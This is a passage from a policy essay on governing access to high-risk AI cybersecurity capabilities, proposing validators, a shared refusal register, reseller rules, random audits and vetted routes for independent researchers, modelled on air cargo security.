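Under differential access, another idea from 2025, a developer decides which defenders would do the most good with a capability and then works out how to get it to them safely. The developer promotes low-risk capabilities widely, manages access to more dangerous ones, and denies the most dangerous to all but a few. Water utilities and schools are frequent targets but may be unable to run an advanced model securely, so the developer can reach them through the companies that supply or protect their systems. Unlike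 checks on applicants, this approach gives developers a reason to look for people who have not applied. It can also widen the gap between rich and poor organisations if developers choose mainly those with the best security.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* takes the decision away from developers. It assigns each AI system to one of three tiers based on its capability, autonomy, area of use and safety. If these assessments suggest different tiers, the strictest applies, so a developer could not get a powerful system into the open tier by calling it educational. National AI safety institutes would administer the tiers, and an international standards body would publish common criteria. The proposal would add the outside authority that air cargo has and AI access mostly lacks. It gives much less detail on how to vet individual customers, and it depends on institutions and tests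 that are still immature. The paper also acknowledges that restricting the most capable systems would concentrate power in fewer hands.

### A design based on the cargo record

The cargo record suggests combining five measures: independent validators, a shared register of refusals, rules for resellers, random checks on trusted users, and a practical way for unknown users to get access. One company could introduce some of these alone, but validators and the register would work best if competing companies cooperated.

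Independent validators would inspect organisations that apply for the most permissive tiers. They would test the security controls that applicants now only attest to, interview the person responsible for access and write a report that any participating AI company could use. Unlike airlines in the ACC3 scheme, applicants should not choose their own validator. The AI companies could assign one from an approved list and have applicants pay a fixed fee into a common fund. Each company would still decide whether to grant access, so one wrongly favourable report would not automatically give an applicant access to every restricted model. Somebody would have to accredit the validators, and the companies and the US government would probably argue about who should do it, as they have about who chooses the customers.

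The cost would fall hardest on small firms. Under an older scheme, the UK Civil Aviation Authority charged £818 for a known consignor's application, including the inspection visit, and £1,890 for a regulated agent that screened cargo. Inspecting a security firm's network would probably cost more. The AI companies could limit visits to the upper tiers and subsidise the smallest applicants. The other objection is privacy, since a validator might see clients' names and unfixed weaknesses. To reduce that risk, validators could record whether each control works and leave client material on the firm's premises.

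A shared register of refusals would make it harder for an applicant caught lying to one company to try the next. Egan and Heim proposed that computing providers share information to catch customers who split their purchases among several providers. They warned that American competition law might restrict this, but noted that US authorities had accepted sharing information about cybersecurity threats. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

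One company's mistake could count against an honest person everywhere the register is used. The register should therefore list only refusals for deception or serious misuse, because a missing certificate is not evidence of bad faith. Entries should expire, and people should be able to see and challenge their own. A match should lead to a closer review rather than an automatic rejection. These protections cost money because somebody has to investigate complaints. An attacker could still return with a new identity, though each attempt would cost more.

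Rules for resellers would cover anyone who passes on a restricted capability, including firms that do security work for clients. The EU limits whom approved hauliers may pass a job to, and this is a good model. A reseller of AI access would have to keep a record of every final user, give each a stable code and pass requests only through approved companies. A testing firm would have to confirm that its client controls the system under test. The firm would lose its approval for skipping these steps, even if no attack followed.

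Large security companies could handle this work more easily than small ones, so the rules might drive some small firms out. Standard forms and an automatic test of website ownership would reduce the work. Clients may also object to an AI company learning that they have hired someone to look for weaknesses. The reseller could keep their names and send the AI company only the codes, and a validator could check a sample of codes against the records. A dishonest reseller could still invent clients, but the validator could check by telephoning a few of them.

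Each month, the provider should also select some approved customers at random and ask them to explain a few sessions and show that they had permission for the tests involved. The selection should not depend on the customer's record, because an attacker will try to keep that clean. If a provider picked 5 per cent of its approved customers each month, a customer who stayed for a year would have about a 46 per cent chance of at least one review. A provider with 10,000 approved customers would carry out 500 reviews a month.

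Those reviews would need skilled staff, and most would find nothing wrong. They would also interrupt honest customers, so the provider should keep each review short. The privacy objection is stronger, particularly from banks and other organisations that are careful about who sees their data. For customers with zero data retention, the provider could choose the sessions and a validator could read them on the customer's own systems. The customer would have to store the material long enough for the validator to read it, as Anthropic and OpenAI already envisage in their new systems. The customer must not be able to choose or edit the sample, because a dishonest firm would present its most innocent work.

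Unknown users need a way to get access that doesn't require an established employer or professional certificate. For routine defensive work, they should be able to use the ordinary model, with filters precise enough to allow such work. For riskier work, they could go through an approved intermediary, as a small shipper goes through a forwarder. OpenAI's partner programme could provide this route. It is for companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A user could submit code to one of these companies and get back a repaired version without controlling the restricted model.

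That would not be enough for an independent researcher who needs to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. They should be able to verify their identity and run the exploit in a sealed test environment that the provider controls. Wybitul suggests manual approval for now where formal certificates are unavailable. A provider could accept a record of responsibly reported flaws, or a reference from an established software project, as partial evidence. Manual decisions are slow and inconsistent, and a sealed environment costs money to run. Charging users the full cost would exclude many of the people this route is meant for, so the AI companies should pay part of it.

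Identity checks also create a privacy risk that small shippers rarely face. A parcel's label shows a name and address, while an AI account may hold years of private conversations, such as those of people who use AI as a therapist, an example BlueDot Impact gives. The provider should store the identity record separately from conversations and consult it only when a request falls into a restricted category. Someone who proved their identity to ask about a virus would then not have their name attached to their other conversations.
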